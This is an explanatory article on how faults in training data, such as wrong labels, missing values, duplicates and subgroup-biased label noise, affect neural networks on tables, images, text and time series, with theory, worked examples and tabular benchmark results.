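# How training-data quality affects deep learning on tables, images, text and time series

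## What training-data quality means and how its effects are measured

Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks, which are layered mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. A network learns a task from examples. For each example, the training procedure compares the network's output with the supplied answer and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Faults in the examples affect the finished model through these same adjustments. If a photograph of a wolf is labelled "dog", training moves the parameters towards calling that wolf a dog.

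The harm done by faulty training data depends on the fault, the network and the kind of data. In a table, each row is one example, such as a customer of a telephone company. Columns called features hold details such as the contract type and the monthly charge. The last column holds the label, the value that the model has to predict, such as whether the customer left. An image is a grid of pixel values, such as a photograph of a skin lesion with the diagnosis as its label. Text is a sequence of words, such as a film review with the label "positive". A time series is a sequence of measurements with timestamps, such as a ten-second heart recording. A model can also learn from text without labels. In pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model, the model learns to predict each next word, so the correct answers are already in the text. Fine-tuning then continues the training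 on a smaller, chosen dataset.

Most experiments compare a handful of model families. A multilayer perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, passes its input through successive layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image or a series, so it detects a local pattern wherever it occurs. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, computes how much weight to give every other part of the input when processing each part. Boosted decision trees, the usual alternative to neural networks on tables, are small trees of yes-or-no questions added one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees.

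### Quality dimensions

*Data Quality Awareness* (Dong, Sahri and Palpanas, 2024) defines data quality as how well data suit a specific task, so the same dataset can be good for one task and poor for another. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires the training data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. To measure quality, researchers divide it into dimensions, each a measurable aspect of a dataset. They have proposed more than 200, according to *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026). Most experiments on neural networks concern seven of these, and an invented table of six customer records illustrates problems with five of the seven.

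| Row | Contract | Months as customer | Monthly charge (€) | Left? | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | monthly | 3 | 70 | yes | none |
| 2 | two-year | 40 | 50 | yes | label correctness: this customer stayed |
| 3 | monthly | 12 | 96 | no | feature accuracy: the true charge is 69 |
| 4 | two-year | – | 40 | no | completeness: a value is missing |
| 5 | 2 yrs | 30 | 45 | no | consistent representation: a second spelling of "two-year" |
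| 6 | 2 yrs | 30 | 45 | no | uniqueness: row 5 again |

A person can tell that "2 yrs" in row 5 means "two-year". Many models, however, receive each category as a separate yes-or-no column, which makes the two spellings as different as "monthly" and "two-year".

Class balance and coverage are properties of the whole table. Class balance is poor because only one row in six describes a customer who left, although the recorded labels show two because row 2 is mislabeled. No customer has a one-year contract, so the table has a gap in coverage and a model can't learn anything about that group from these rows.

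Mohammed, Budach and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of data quality on machine learning performance on tabular data*, turned all of these except coverage into scores, in order to test how 19 algorithms respond when the scores fall. For a feature *c* in a table of *n* rows,

Completeness(*c*) = 1 − missing(*c*) / *n*,

and the table's score is the average over its features. The months column has one gap in six rows and scores 0.83. The other two features score 1, which gives the table 0.94.

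Feature accuracy takes two formulas. For a categorical feature, one with a fixed set of values such as the contract type, it is the share of correct entries, 1 − mismatches(*c*) / *n*. For a numerical feature it is

Accuracy(*c*) = 1 − average distance(*c*) / mean(*c*),

where the average distance is the mean absolute gap between recorded and true values, and the mean is that of the true values. The swapped digits in row 3 put one charge 27 euros off, or 4.5 euros per row. Against a true mean of 53.2 euros, the column scores 0.92. Dividing by the mean makes columns in euros and columns in months comparable, but it leaves the score without a floor. Had the clerk typed 690 for 69, the column would score −0.95. Label correctness uses the same formulas on the label column, here 0.83. The share of wrong labels, 17% in this case, is the noise rate.

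These accuracy scores require known true values, which are usually unavailable outside experiments. The international standard ISO/IEC 25024 defines one form of accuracy as the number of accurate values divided by the number that ought to be accurate, but Jung and colleagues point out that it gives no rule for deciding which values are accurate. *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026) had no reference measurements for PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 heart recordings, so it used entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a signal is, as a stand-in for accuracy. It could not compute any score for label noise (wrong target values in the training data) because a single annotator labelled most recordings. PTB-XL also gives every patient older than 99 an age of 300 to protect their privacy, but a model receives the 300 as an ordinary number.

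Becker and colleagues reject judging training data solely by how well a model trained on it performs, because performance also depends on the architecture, the training settings and the test data. For example, adding rare cases to a medical dataset can lower a model's average score while making the model more useful in a clinic.

### The same defects in images, text and time series

| Dimension | Images | Text | Time series |
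|---|---|---|---|
| Label correctness | wrong diagnosis for a skin photograph | "positive" on a hostile review | wrong diagnosis for a heart recording |
| Feature accuracy | blur, over- or underexposure | scanning errors | spikes, sensor noise |
| Completeness | unclear or cut-off content | truncated documents | gaps |
| Consistent representation | pixel values from 0 to 255 in one source, 0 to 1 in another | mixed spellings or formats | mixed units or sampling rates |
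| Uniqueness | near-identical pictures | near-identical pages | repeated timestamps |
| Class balance | few pictures of a rare disease | few hostile reviews | few recordings of a fault |
| Coverage | no pictures of darker skin | absent topics or languages | no winter months |

Duplicates take different forms in different types of data. Exact copies are easy to find in a table, but duplicate pictures rarely match pixel for pixel. To test duplicate detectors, *A Data-Centric Perspective on the Influence of Image Data Quality* (2025) replaced 12% of a set of images with versions that differed slightly in brightness, contrast and saturation. Defining duplicates in text requires a threshold. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which presents a large collection of openly licensed writing, counts two documents as duplicates if they share more than 90% of their 20-grams (runs of twenty consecutive words).

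Data collected from the web also includes irrelevant images and text. Annotators for *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for cleaning image data, had to decide whether each picture belonged in a collection of skin conditions. In the quality check that *WanJuanSiLu* (2025) describes for web text in low-resource languages, irrelevant content was about two and a half times as common as incomplete content. When the next word is the target, as in pretraining, a scanning error in the text makes both the input and the target wrong.

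Time series can also have quality problems related to their timestamps. Spinnato and Landi (2025), in *PYRREGULAR*, separate uneven sampling, where the intervals between measurements vary, from partial observation, where an expected value is absent. Either can occur without the other. For example, a vehicle's position record may have very irregular timestamps but no missing values. Sensors can also record the same timestamp twice. *A systematic data characteristic understanding framework towards physical-sensor big data challenges* (2025) distinguishes repeats with the same value, which are plain duplicates, from repeats with different values, which contradict each other.

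### Where wrong labels and missing values fall

Two datasets with the same noise rate can harm a model to very different degrees, depending on which examples are mislabeled. In random noise, every example is equally likely to have a wrong label, whatever its class or features. *Fault Lines* (Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, 2025), a benchmark of label noise in tables, gives the example of a clerk who mistypes entries in credit files.

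In class-dependent noise, the probability of a wrong label depends on the true class. A transition matrix records these probabilities, and its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that an example of true class *i* carries the label *j*. With three classes and 20% random noise spread evenly over the wrong labels, each diagonal entry is 0.8 and every other entry is 0.1. If annotators often mistake wolves for dogs but seldom dogs for wolves, the wolf-to-dog entry is larger than the dog-to-wolf entry.

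Feature-dependent noise varies with the individual example as well as its true label. With *x* for the features, *y* for the true label and *ỹ* for the recorded one, *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) writes it as P(*ỹ* | *x*, *y*), so no single matrix can describe it. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to get a wrong diagnosis than a clear one. That paper treats two-class problems and assumes that, for every *x*, the probability *a* that a true positive is labelled negative and the probability *b* that a true negative is labelled positive add up to less than 1. A positive label appears with probability 1 − *a* for true positives and *b* for true negatives, so if *a* + *b* = 1, these are equal and the label carries no information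 about the truth.

The statistical names for types of label noise are easy to confuse. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) follows a common usage in which "noisy at random" means class-dependent noise, "noisy completely at random" means random noise, and "noisy not at random" means feature-dependent noise.

Biased noise is concentrated in certain classes or subgroups, so it skews the data in one direction. Jackson and colleagues create it by flipping labels only within a subgroup, and more often for one class than for the other. In their diabetes example, clinicians too readily assume that overweight patients have the disease but rarely reverse a confirmed diagnosis. In a large group of similar patients, moderate random noise leaves most labels correct, but biased noise can make most of them wrong. The benchmark found models far less robust to biased noise than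 to random noise.

The statistician Donald Rubin introduced a parallel classification for missing values in 1976. Spinnato and Landi illustrate it with wristbands that record heart rates. Values are missing completely at random if a device sometimes fails to synchronise for unrelated reasons. They are missing at random if the gaps depend only on recorded information, for instance if they cluster at weekends among users with low recorded activity. They are missing not at random if users take the wristband off when they feel unwell, so that the missing readings are the high ones. Spinnato and Landi add structural missingness, such as the week-long gaps that follow a faulty software update.

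Most networks require missing values to be filled in, so it matters why they are missing. Imputation means estimating a missing value from the recorded ones. If high earners tend to withhold their income, an example from *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025), estimates from the people who did answer will be too low. A gap can also be informative. In a table of house sales, an empty field for the year the garage was built often means that the house has no garage.

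### Three places to put the errors

Researchers score a trained model on a test set of examples they held back from training. An experiment can add errors to the training data, the test data or both, and Mohammed and colleagues ran all three versions.

When only the training data contains errors, any drop in the test score comes from what the model learned. This is the case when a company buys cheap labels from crowd workers and has experts check a small test set. Training on data with missing values and testing on complete data also suits a statistician who wants to estimate a model's parameters correctly, a goal that *Increasing Missingness to Reduce Bias* (2026) distinguishes from high test accuracy.

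When only the test inputs contain errors, the test measures how well a model trained on clean data handles dirty data in use, but not how training on dirty data would affect it. Wrong test labels don't measure either effect. They make the score itself inaccurate, so a perfect classifier scores 90% on a test set with 10% wrong labels.

Errors commonly occur in both the training and test data, because the same form or sensor often supplies both sets. A model trained on data with placeholders can learn to handle them, so its score may fall less than if only the test data contained them. If both sets have biased labels, the score can be very misleading, because copying the bias raises it. Real cases are often more complicated. For example, Nevin et al. (2025), in *The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines*, study regression models whose training and test data were cleaned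 differently.

### Scores

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, can be misleadingly high on unbalanced data. If nine in ten customers stay, a model that predicts "stays" for everyone is 90% accurate. The F1 score for leavers combines precision (the share of predicted leavers who did leave) with recall (the share of actual leavers that the model found) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The model that always predicts "stays" has an F1 of 0.95 for stayers and 0 for leavers, an average of 0.47.

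AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen leaver above a randomly chosen stayer. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Jackson and colleagues report it as well as accuracy because many of their datasets are unbalanced.

When a model predicts a number, such as a house price, the usual score is R². It equals 1 minus the ratio of the model's total squared error to the total squared error of always predicting the average. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average, and negative for one that does worse.

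Loss is the error measure that training reduces, so lower is better. For a language model, it is typically the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. If the model gave that word a probability of one quarter, the loss for that word is ln 4, or about 1.39.

Robustness is how little any of these scores drops as training-data quality declines. The model that scores best on clean data is not necessarily the most robust.

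### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Theoretical analyses start from assumptions, such as a simple model and random noise at a known rate, and derive the consequences. They can explain why an effect occurs and identify the noise rate at which learning becomes impossible. How well the results apply to a large network depends on how closely the network and its data match the assumptions.

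Injected errors are defects that researchers add to a dataset in known amounts. Nothing else changes between runs, so a difference in the score is the effect of the defect, and the researchers know the original values. The main weakness is that injected errors can be unrealistic. Spinnato and Landi note that benchmarks for irregular time series are often made by deleting valid observations from regular series, which can lose the structure of real gaps. The original data also contain errors, so "20% noise" usually means 20% on top of an unknown amount.

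In a filtering comparison, researchers train one model on an unfiltered dataset and another on what remains after they remove the examples they judge poor. This method tests the effect of naturally occurring defects and can be used at the scale of commercial language models, but the cause of any improvement is hard to identify. For example, the pipeline in *The Common Pile v0.1* removes non-English text, pages full of scanning errors, boilerplate and duplicates. If a model trained on the filtered text performs better, the improvement may come from any of these removals or from the change in subject matter that filtering causes.

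In an audit, people re-examine a real dataset for defects. For *CleanPatrick*, three dermatologists judged which labels were wrong, and images were marked as off-topic or near duplicates only when experts agreed unanimously. An audit shows which defects occur and how often, and so which noise rates are worth injecting in experiments. Measuring how much those defects harm a model requires correcting them and retraining it.

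## What theory predicts about learning from imperfect data

Given enough examples, a network trained on faulty labels can learn at most how often each recorded label occurs among inputs of a given kind, because it isn't given the true labels. This is enough to predict the true label if it is still the most frequent one, although the network may need many more examples to learn which label is most frequent.

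### Random errors and the most frequent label

Suppose a software fault in a dataset of photographs of ten animal species replaces 60% of the labels with a species drawn at random from all ten. A wolf photograph keeps its original label 40% of the time and is randomly assigned "wolf" another 6% of the time, so it is labeled correctly 46% of the time. Each of the nine wrong labels appears 6% of the time. The noise rate is 54%, but a model that has learned these frequencies and picks the most frequent label will classify every wolf correctly.

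Ambiguous pictures behave the same way. If the fault redraws a share *r* of the labels over *K* classes, a class with true probability *p* appears among the recorded labels with frequency

*q* = (1 − *r*)*p* + *r*/*K*.

With the same 60% redrawn, a blurred picture that has a 70% chance of showing a wolf and a 30% chance of showing a dog gets the label "wolf" 34% of the time and "dog" 18%. Since *q* rises with *p* whenever *r* is below 1, the ranking of the classes stays the same. A redrawn label is wrong with probability (*K* − 1)/*K*, so redrawing every label produces that noise rate and leaves the labels with no information. This noise rate is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand.

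Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that below this threshold a consistent network approaches the best possible classifier as the number of examples grows, without correcting for noise or knowing the noise rate. A network is consistent if its estimates of the label frequencies converge to the real frequencies. The best possible classifier always picks the most probable true class, so it still errs where classes overlap. Other mathematicians had already proved consistency for several kinds of network, including some with more parameters than examples, when trained with particular settings. Priebe and colleagues also trained ordinary convolutional networks, without enforcing consistency, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). Accuracy fell very slowly until the noise rate came close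 to 90%.

The theorem covers the choice of class but not its probability. For two classes, *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that label noise turns a true probability *m* into *a* + (*b* − *a*)*m*, where *a* is the probability that annotators mark a true negative as positive and *b* is the probability that they mark a true positive as positive. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, a patient whose true risk is 90% appears to have a risk of 74%. The likelier diagnosis stays the same, but a doctor who weighs the risk against a treatment's side effects would be using the wrong number.

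The 90% figure also requires the errors to spread evenly over the wrong classes. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, calculated that if the errors in each class fall on only *s* wrong classes, the tipping point is *s*/(*s* + 1). If every mislabelled wolf is labelled a dog, *s* is 1 and the tipping point is 50%, however many classes there are. According to Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, evenly spread noise is the only kind that leaves the best prediction unchanged for every possible dataset. If each input has just one possible class, the true label only has to stay more common than any single wrong one. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) points out that when noise is uneven, the model that scores best on the noisy labels may not be the best on clean ones.

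### The price in examples

Random label errors slow learning. Suppose that 60% of a group of similar inputs are positive and that 20% of all labels are flipped at random. The recorded share of positives is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%, so the lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 6. In general, a flip rate ρ multiplies the lead by 1 − 2ρ. Because the sampling error of an observed share falls with the square root of the number of examples, detecting a lead 0.6 times as large takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many examples. Where classes overlap heavily, *n* labels with flip rate ρ are therefore about as useful as *n*(1 − 2ρ)² correct ones. Ten thousand labels are about as useful as 3,600 correct ones at a flip rate of 20%, and as 400 at 40%.

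Zhu and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee an excess error (the error beyond that of the best possible classifier) smaller than a constant times 1/(κ√*n*), where κ is the ratio of the noisy lead to the clean one, or 1 − 2ρ for random flips. Training as if all labels were correct comes within a constant and a logarithmic factor of this limit, so cleverer algorithms can't guarantee much less error. Earlier, van Rooyen and Williamson (2015) had shown in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* that label noise worsens the constant in front of the 1/√*n* rate but not the rate itself. They used these constants to decide which labels to buy on a fixed budget. By the formula above, labels with 20% random errors are the better purchase if they cost less than 36% as much as correct ones.

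Label errors do more harm when classes barely overlap, because one correct label is then enough to identify the class of every similar input. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) measures a label's value by its mutual information with the truth, which is how much seeing the label reduces uncertainty about the true class. With ten equally common classes, a correct label carries 2.3 units and a label that is right only 20% of the time carries 0.044. By that measure, 60,000 such labels are worth 60,000 × 0.044/2.3, or about 1,150, correct ones. On MNIST, a small convolutional network needed about 1,000 correct labels to match its result with the 60,000 noisy ones. The same calculation values 10,000 two-class labels with 20% flips at about 2,800 correct ones instead of 3,600. The animal photographs with 60% of their labels redrawn keep about 19% of their value.

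### Errors that push in one direction

Biased noise can do lasting damage at a far lower noise rate. Suppose a subgroup makes up 25% of the rows in a medical table and 60% of its members truly have the disease. Clinicians record 30% of those positives as negative and make no other mistakes. Only 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 4.5% of all labels are wrong, but the subgroup's observed positive rate drops to 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, so the best prediction for its members based on the recorded data changes from positive to negative.

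| | Correct labels | 30% of the subgroup's positives recorded as negative | 30% of all labels flipped at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the whole table | 0% | 4.5% | 30% |
| Observed positive rate in the subgroup | 60% | 42% | 54% |
| Best prediction for the subgroup | positive | negative | positive |
| True accuracy of that prediction | 60% | 40% | 60% |

More rows of the same kind would not help, because they would only make the 42% estimate more precise. Extra rows can make up for random label flips, but correcting for biased labels takes better labels or outside knowledge of the bias.

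Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, worked out when the best prediction survives. Let η be the true probability of a positive, and let ρ₁ and ρ₀ be the error rates for true positives and true negatives, which together must stay below 1. The prediction survives if

(ρ₁ − ρ₀) / ((2η − 1)(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)) < 1.

In the example the left side is 0.3/(0.2 × 0.7) = 2.14, so the prediction flips. For a subgroup with a true rate of 90%, it would be 0.54, and the same clinicians' errors would not change the prediction. Predictions are easier to flip when the true rate is close to 50%. At a true rate of 60%, missing just over one positive in six is enough, and those errors make up about 2.5% of the labels in the table.

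The flip also requires a model that can recognise the subgroup. If it can't, and the other 75% of patients have the same true rate of 60%, the pooled rate in the labels is 55.5% and the model still predicts "positive" for everyone. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) tested this on medical images by relabelling 25% of one group's positives as negative. Accuracy did not fall significantly where a network could identify the group only with an AUC below 0.9. More separable groups lost more accuracy. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) found that group size also matters in mammograms. Biased labels in a recognisable minority mainly changed how the network represented that minority, but biased labels in a recognisable majority changed its representation of every subgroup.

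Such bias can make a group's data worse than no data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) measured fairness by equal opportunity, which compares the share of actual positives a model finds in each group. Once 20% of the disadvantaged group's positives were mislabelled as negative, leaving the group out of the training set gave a fairer model than including it.

Errors tied to the features of individual examples can be just as harmful. Oyen and colleagues found that the worst errors affect the clearest examples, far from any class boundary, and always assign the most plausible wrong class. These errors create a new boundary in the wrong place. In their test on artificial two-dimensional data, a small network lost significant accuracy at noise rates of 10% and 20%, well below the 50% and 90% thresholds. Because the data were built to be unfavourable, the result shows the damage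 possible in a bad case rather than the typical damage.

### Noise in the inputs

Feature noise weakens the relations that a model can find. Suppose that an outcome *y* depends on a feature *x*, measured from its average, and that each recorded *x* contains an unrelated random error with variance σ². A model that predicts *y* as *v* times the recorded *x* then has an average squared error of

(error on clean inputs) + σ²*v*².

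The extra term penalises steep slopes, so the best-fitting slope equals the true slope times var(*x*)/(var(*x*) + σ²). If the error's standard deviation is half the feature's, this factor is 1/1.25 = 0.8, and a true effect of 10 euros per unit is estimated as 8. A slope of 8 predicts better than 10 if the inputs in use are equally noisy, but worse if only the training data are noisy.

A penalty on large parameters is also a standard form of regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting accidents of its training data (overfitting). Christopher Bishop proved in 1995 that adding small random noise to a neural network's inputs has nearly the same effect as penalising how sharply its output changes with those inputs. Small feature noise can therefore help a network that has few examples, but it hurts one that depends on precise values. Bishop's result applies to noise that changes each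 time the network sees an example. A recorded error, such as a clerk's typo, stays the same on every pass through the data, so a large network can learn it.

Adding new label errors during training can also help. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) finds that this improves learning on two-class data with a weak signal. It cites earlier proofs that such noise steers training towards flat minima, which are solutions whose loss barely changes when the parameters shift slightly. Both results concern noise added during training, so they are not a reason to leave fixed errors in a dataset.

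### Missing values and placeholders

A flexible learner can cope with gaps that are all filled with the same constant. If the constant never occurs as a real value, such as −1 for months as a customer, the filled row contains the same information as the row with the gap. The best prediction from the available data is then still a function of the filled row, and a consistent learner will find it given enough data. This holds whatever the reason for the gap. If customers with a missing entry leave unusually often, the learner can pick that up from the −1.

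Rigid models can't treat a placeholder for missing values separately from real values. Suppose that a missing entry for a customer's months of service is recorded as −1. Half of brand-new customers leave, the share falls slowly with each month, and only 20% of customers with a missing entry leave. A straight line can't pass near 20% at −1 and 50% at 0 and then fall slowly, so the placeholder also spoils the estimates for complete rows. A tree or a network can fit the jump between −1 and 0, and a linear model can do so with an extra yes-or-no column that marks missing entries. Similarly, a flexible model can easily isolate the age of 300 in the heart recordings mentioned earlier, but that value badly distorts the fit of a linear model.

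The argument also assumes that the table has enough rows and that values keep going missing for the same reasons. Twenty features that can each be missing allow about a million combinations of missing values, and most tables contain few or no rows for most of them. If values go missing for a different reason once the model is in use, for example because a new form makes a field optional, what the model learned about the placeholder no longer applies.

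### From the limits to finite networks

All the favourable results assume that the model can represent the frequencies of the recorded labels. Cannings and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail even when the label noise is random. Linear discriminant analysis fits one bell-shaped cloud of points to each class. With classes of 90% and 10% and 30% random flips, 27 of every 34 examples recorded as the rare class really belong to the common one, so the method puts the rare class's cloud in the wrong place. Its error stayed above the best possible 7.0% however many examples it was trained on, while two methods with more flexibility came close to that minimum.

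The results also assume many similar examples, so that correct labels can outweigh wrong ones. Real datasets contain some inputs that resemble no others. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that the best strategy for these inputs is to fit the recorded label as long as it is more likely to be right than any other, even though the model will then learn some errors.

Guarantees for a finite number of examples are loose. *The Exploration of Error Bounds in Classification with Noisy Labels* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) bounds the excess error of networks whose weights stay under a limit *B*, including when examples depend on one another, as successive sensor readings do. One term of the bound shrinks as *B*^(−τ/(*d* + 1)), where *d* is the number of inputs and τ measures how smooth the true relation is. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so with τ = 1,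 halving this term requires multiplying *B* by 2^3073. Liu and colleagues improve on this by assuming that real inputs lie near a surface of much lower dimension. Their bound also measures error against the noisy labels, so when the noise is biased, a small value does not guarantee correct predictions.

Random label errors below the theoretical threshold can still lower accuracy on finite datasets. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) made half of the training labels wrong at random, a share far below the threshold for ten or more classes. Accuracy fell from 95.3% to 85.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.5% to 45.9% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. On the full ImageNet, with 1.28 million images and 1,000 classes, it rose slightly, from 73.8% to 74.8%. Peng and Jin attribute the gain to their design, which gave noisier runs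 more training so that every run saw the same amount of correct labels, but they report that the robustness also held with a fixed training budget. Theory predicts that noise does less harm on larger datasets, although this comparison also changes the number of classes.

Training itself can fail too, because a large network can memorise individual wrong labels instead of averaging over them. Zhu and colleagues found that the accuracy of a convolutional network trained end to end on noisy CIFAR labels dropped steadily as the noise rose. When they instead fitted only a linear classifier to the noisy labels, using features from a network pretrained without labels, accuracy stayed nearly flat. The linear classifier also reached 95.7% accuracy on a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators had mislabelled 40% of the images. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the most likely recorded label differs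 from the most likely true label on at most about 4% of those images.

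## Experiments that add errors to tabular training data

The theoretical results show when label errors change the best prediction, but not how much accuracy an ordinary network loses on an ordinary table. Researchers measure that loss by adding errors to the training data. A model can often infer a garbled word or a blurred patch of a photograph from its surroundings, but the other entries in a table usually don't reveal the correct value of a wrong one. *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that this lack of redundancy makes tables more vulnerable to missing and wrong entries.

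### One defect at a time

Mohammed and colleagues degraded real tables along one quality dimension at a time and tested 19 algorithms for classification, regression and clustering, which groups similar rows without using labels. The first version of the study, *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance* (Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues, 2022), covered 15 algorithms, from simple models to deep networks, and describes how the team made the errors. Several tables already contained errors, so the team first cleaned those tables by hand to get a baseline.

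To make a category inconsistent, they appended numbers to some of its entries, for example changing some "monthly" contracts to "monthly1" or "monthly2". A feature's inconsistency is the smallest number of replacements needed to give each value a single spelling, divided by the number of rows. The table's consistency score is 1 minus the average inconsistency of its features. The six-row customer table from the first section needs two replacements in one of its three features, so it scores 0.89. With one new spelling per category, the score is lowest when half of the entries have the new spelling, and it returns to 1 when all of them do.

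To create missing values, they deleted entries completely at random and filled each gap with a placeholder outside the column's normal range, such as −1 for an age or "empty" for a film's genre. They did not estimate the missing values, because wrong estimates would also have lowered feature accuracy.

Missing values caused problems in all three kinds of task. The results also agreed with CleanML, an earlier benchmark that cleaned real errors from tables instead of adding errors. In CleanML, handling missing values and correcting labels were more likely to improve a classifier than removing duplicates or making spellings consistent. Budach and colleagues also note that the same degraded table can harm one algorithm much more than another.

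Duplicates do little harm, which fits the theory. Copying randomly chosen rows leaves the frequency of each label roughly unchanged. If copies replace new rows, the table has fewer distinct examples, which matters more with 1,000 rows than with a million. A second spelling of a category splits it in two, but in a large table each spelling still has plenty of rows.

Jackson and colleagues cite the 2025 study as evidence that regression models can withstand label noise better than classifiers. Errors in numerical labels can cancel out. If clerks misrecord house prices by up to 20,000 euros in either direction, the average price of similar houses hardly changes, but averaging doesn't help if they always record prices too low.

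Placeholders are most harmful when only the test data contains them, because the model could not learn what they stand for. A decision tree sends a customer whose age is recorded as −1 down the same branches as the youngest customers, and a neural network extrapolates from those customers.

### Random label errors

Jackson and colleagues tested label noise on 15 tables, ranging from 2,220 credit files to 4 million census records, each with a yes-or-no label. They trained 22 models with between 0 and 50% of the labels flipped at random. The table below gives average results for six of the models. FT-Transformer could not run on the two tables with the most features, so its averages cover the other 13.

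| Model | Type | Accuracy with original labels | Accuracy with 30–40% flipped | AUC with original labels | AUC with 30–40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-GBDT | boosted trees with a noise-tolerant loss | 85.4% | 84.3% | 0.830 | 0.790 |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 85.1% | 83.6% | 0.840 | 0.788 |
| FT-Transformer | transformer that computes attention between columns | 85.1% | 84.0% | 0.824 | 0.810 |
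| Multilayer perceptron | plain network | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0.782 | 0.739 |
| ResNet | network with shortcuts between layers | 83.8% | 82.0% | 0.810 | 0.769 |
| Support vector machine | separates the classes by the widest margin | 83.4% | 78.1% | 0.783 | 0.718 |

Every model in the table except the support vector machine loses less than two points of accuracy. Robust-GBDT trained on very noisy labels beats the support vector machine trained on the original ones. AUC falls much further, by 0.04 to 0.05 for the boosted trees and the two simpler networks. The multilayer perceptron's AUC falls about as much as the trees' but starts lower.

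Accuracy can hide the damage because many of the tables are unbalanced. In the sepsis prediction table, only about 1.2% of patients have the condition. If 40% of the labels flip, "no sepsis" is still the most common recorded label, so a model can stay almost 99% accurate by predicting it for everyone. But fewer than 2% of the rows recorded as sepsis are then real cases, which makes it much harder to learn which patients are at higher risk.

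Jackson and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of accuracy up to a 40% flip rate, but a significant loss at 50%, the theoretical limit for two classes. The result up to 40% is limited evidence of robustness because their test, a one-way analysis of variance, compares average accuracy at each noise level without comparing each table's results across levels. The 15 tables differ greatly in difficulty, so the test could easily miss a steady loss of one or two points.

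The averages also combine tables of very different sizes. By the formula *n*(1 − 2ρ)² from the previous section, flipping 40% of labels makes the smallest table's 2,220 rows equivalent to about 90 correct labels and the largest table's 4 million rows equivalent to about 160,000. Larger tables tended to lose less accuracy, but with only 15 tables the correlation was not significant. The number of columns mattered more. Tables with more columns lost more accuracy with both CatBoost (a correlation of −0.75 between columns and the change in accuracy) and FT-Transformer (−0.73). One likely reason is that extra columns give a model more ways to fit wrong labels by accident.

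### Errors concentrated in one subgroup

In the benchmark's other main experiment, on biased noise, Jackson and colleagues set a 30% noise rate within one subgroup of each table, such as patients living in poverty. In the hypertension table, they relabeled poor patients with hypertension as "no hypertension" and changed no other labels. The subgroups make up 19% to 33% of the rows, so only about 7% of all labels were wrong on average.

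Those 7% cut ResNet's AUC by 4.4% on average. Making 30–40% of labels wrong at random cut it by about 5%. On the hypertension table, CatBoost's accuracy also fell more steeply under biased noise than under random noise at the same overall rate. This matches the theory, since errors that all change labels in the same direction can outnumber the correct labels in a subgroup.

In the sepsis table, the errors affect patients with a high heart rate, who make up 19% of the rows, and nearly all the errors change "no sepsis" to "sepsis". False sepsis labels make up more than 5% of the table, while only about 1.2% of patients have the condition. The overall error rate hides this, so the damage looks more surprising than it is. This is a good reason to follow the benchmark's advice to check a sample of labels from each sensitive subgroup.

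### Effects on fairness

Jackson and colleagues also used four measures to compare the models' predictions for the subgroup with those for everyone else. Equality of opportunity compares the share of actual positives that a model finds in each group. Equalised odds also compares the share of actual negatives that it wrongly flags. Demographic parity compares how often it predicts "positive", and predictive parity compares how often its positive predictions are right.

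Biased noise widened the equality-of-opportunity gap by 0.216 on average. For example, a model that had found 80% of the positives in both groups could then find 80% in one and about 58% in the other. The equalised-odds gap grew by up to 0.348 and the demographic-parity gap by up to 0.143. Predictive parity changed considerably for some models but hardly for others.

Errors in training data can make a model much less fair while barely changing its overall score. On the tables for income and public health coverage, ResNet's AUC barely changed but its fairness deteriorated sharply. On the unemployment table, models kept an accuracy of about 97% under biased noise, but the equality-of-opportunity gap of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, rose from about 0.16 to 0.79. The hospital mortality table showed the opposite pattern, with a sharp fall in AUC and fairly stable fairness measures.

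The unemployment results also show how fairness measures can mislead. Only about 3.4% of the people in that table are unemployed, so predicting "employed" for everyone gives almost 97% accuracy and an equality-of-opportunity gap of zero, because the model finds no unemployed person in either group. The two transformers' near-zero gaps on the clean version of this table may therefore reflect either fair predictions or very few positive ones. The multilayer perceptron's predictive-parity gap grew by 700% under biased noise, but it could still be modest if it started small.

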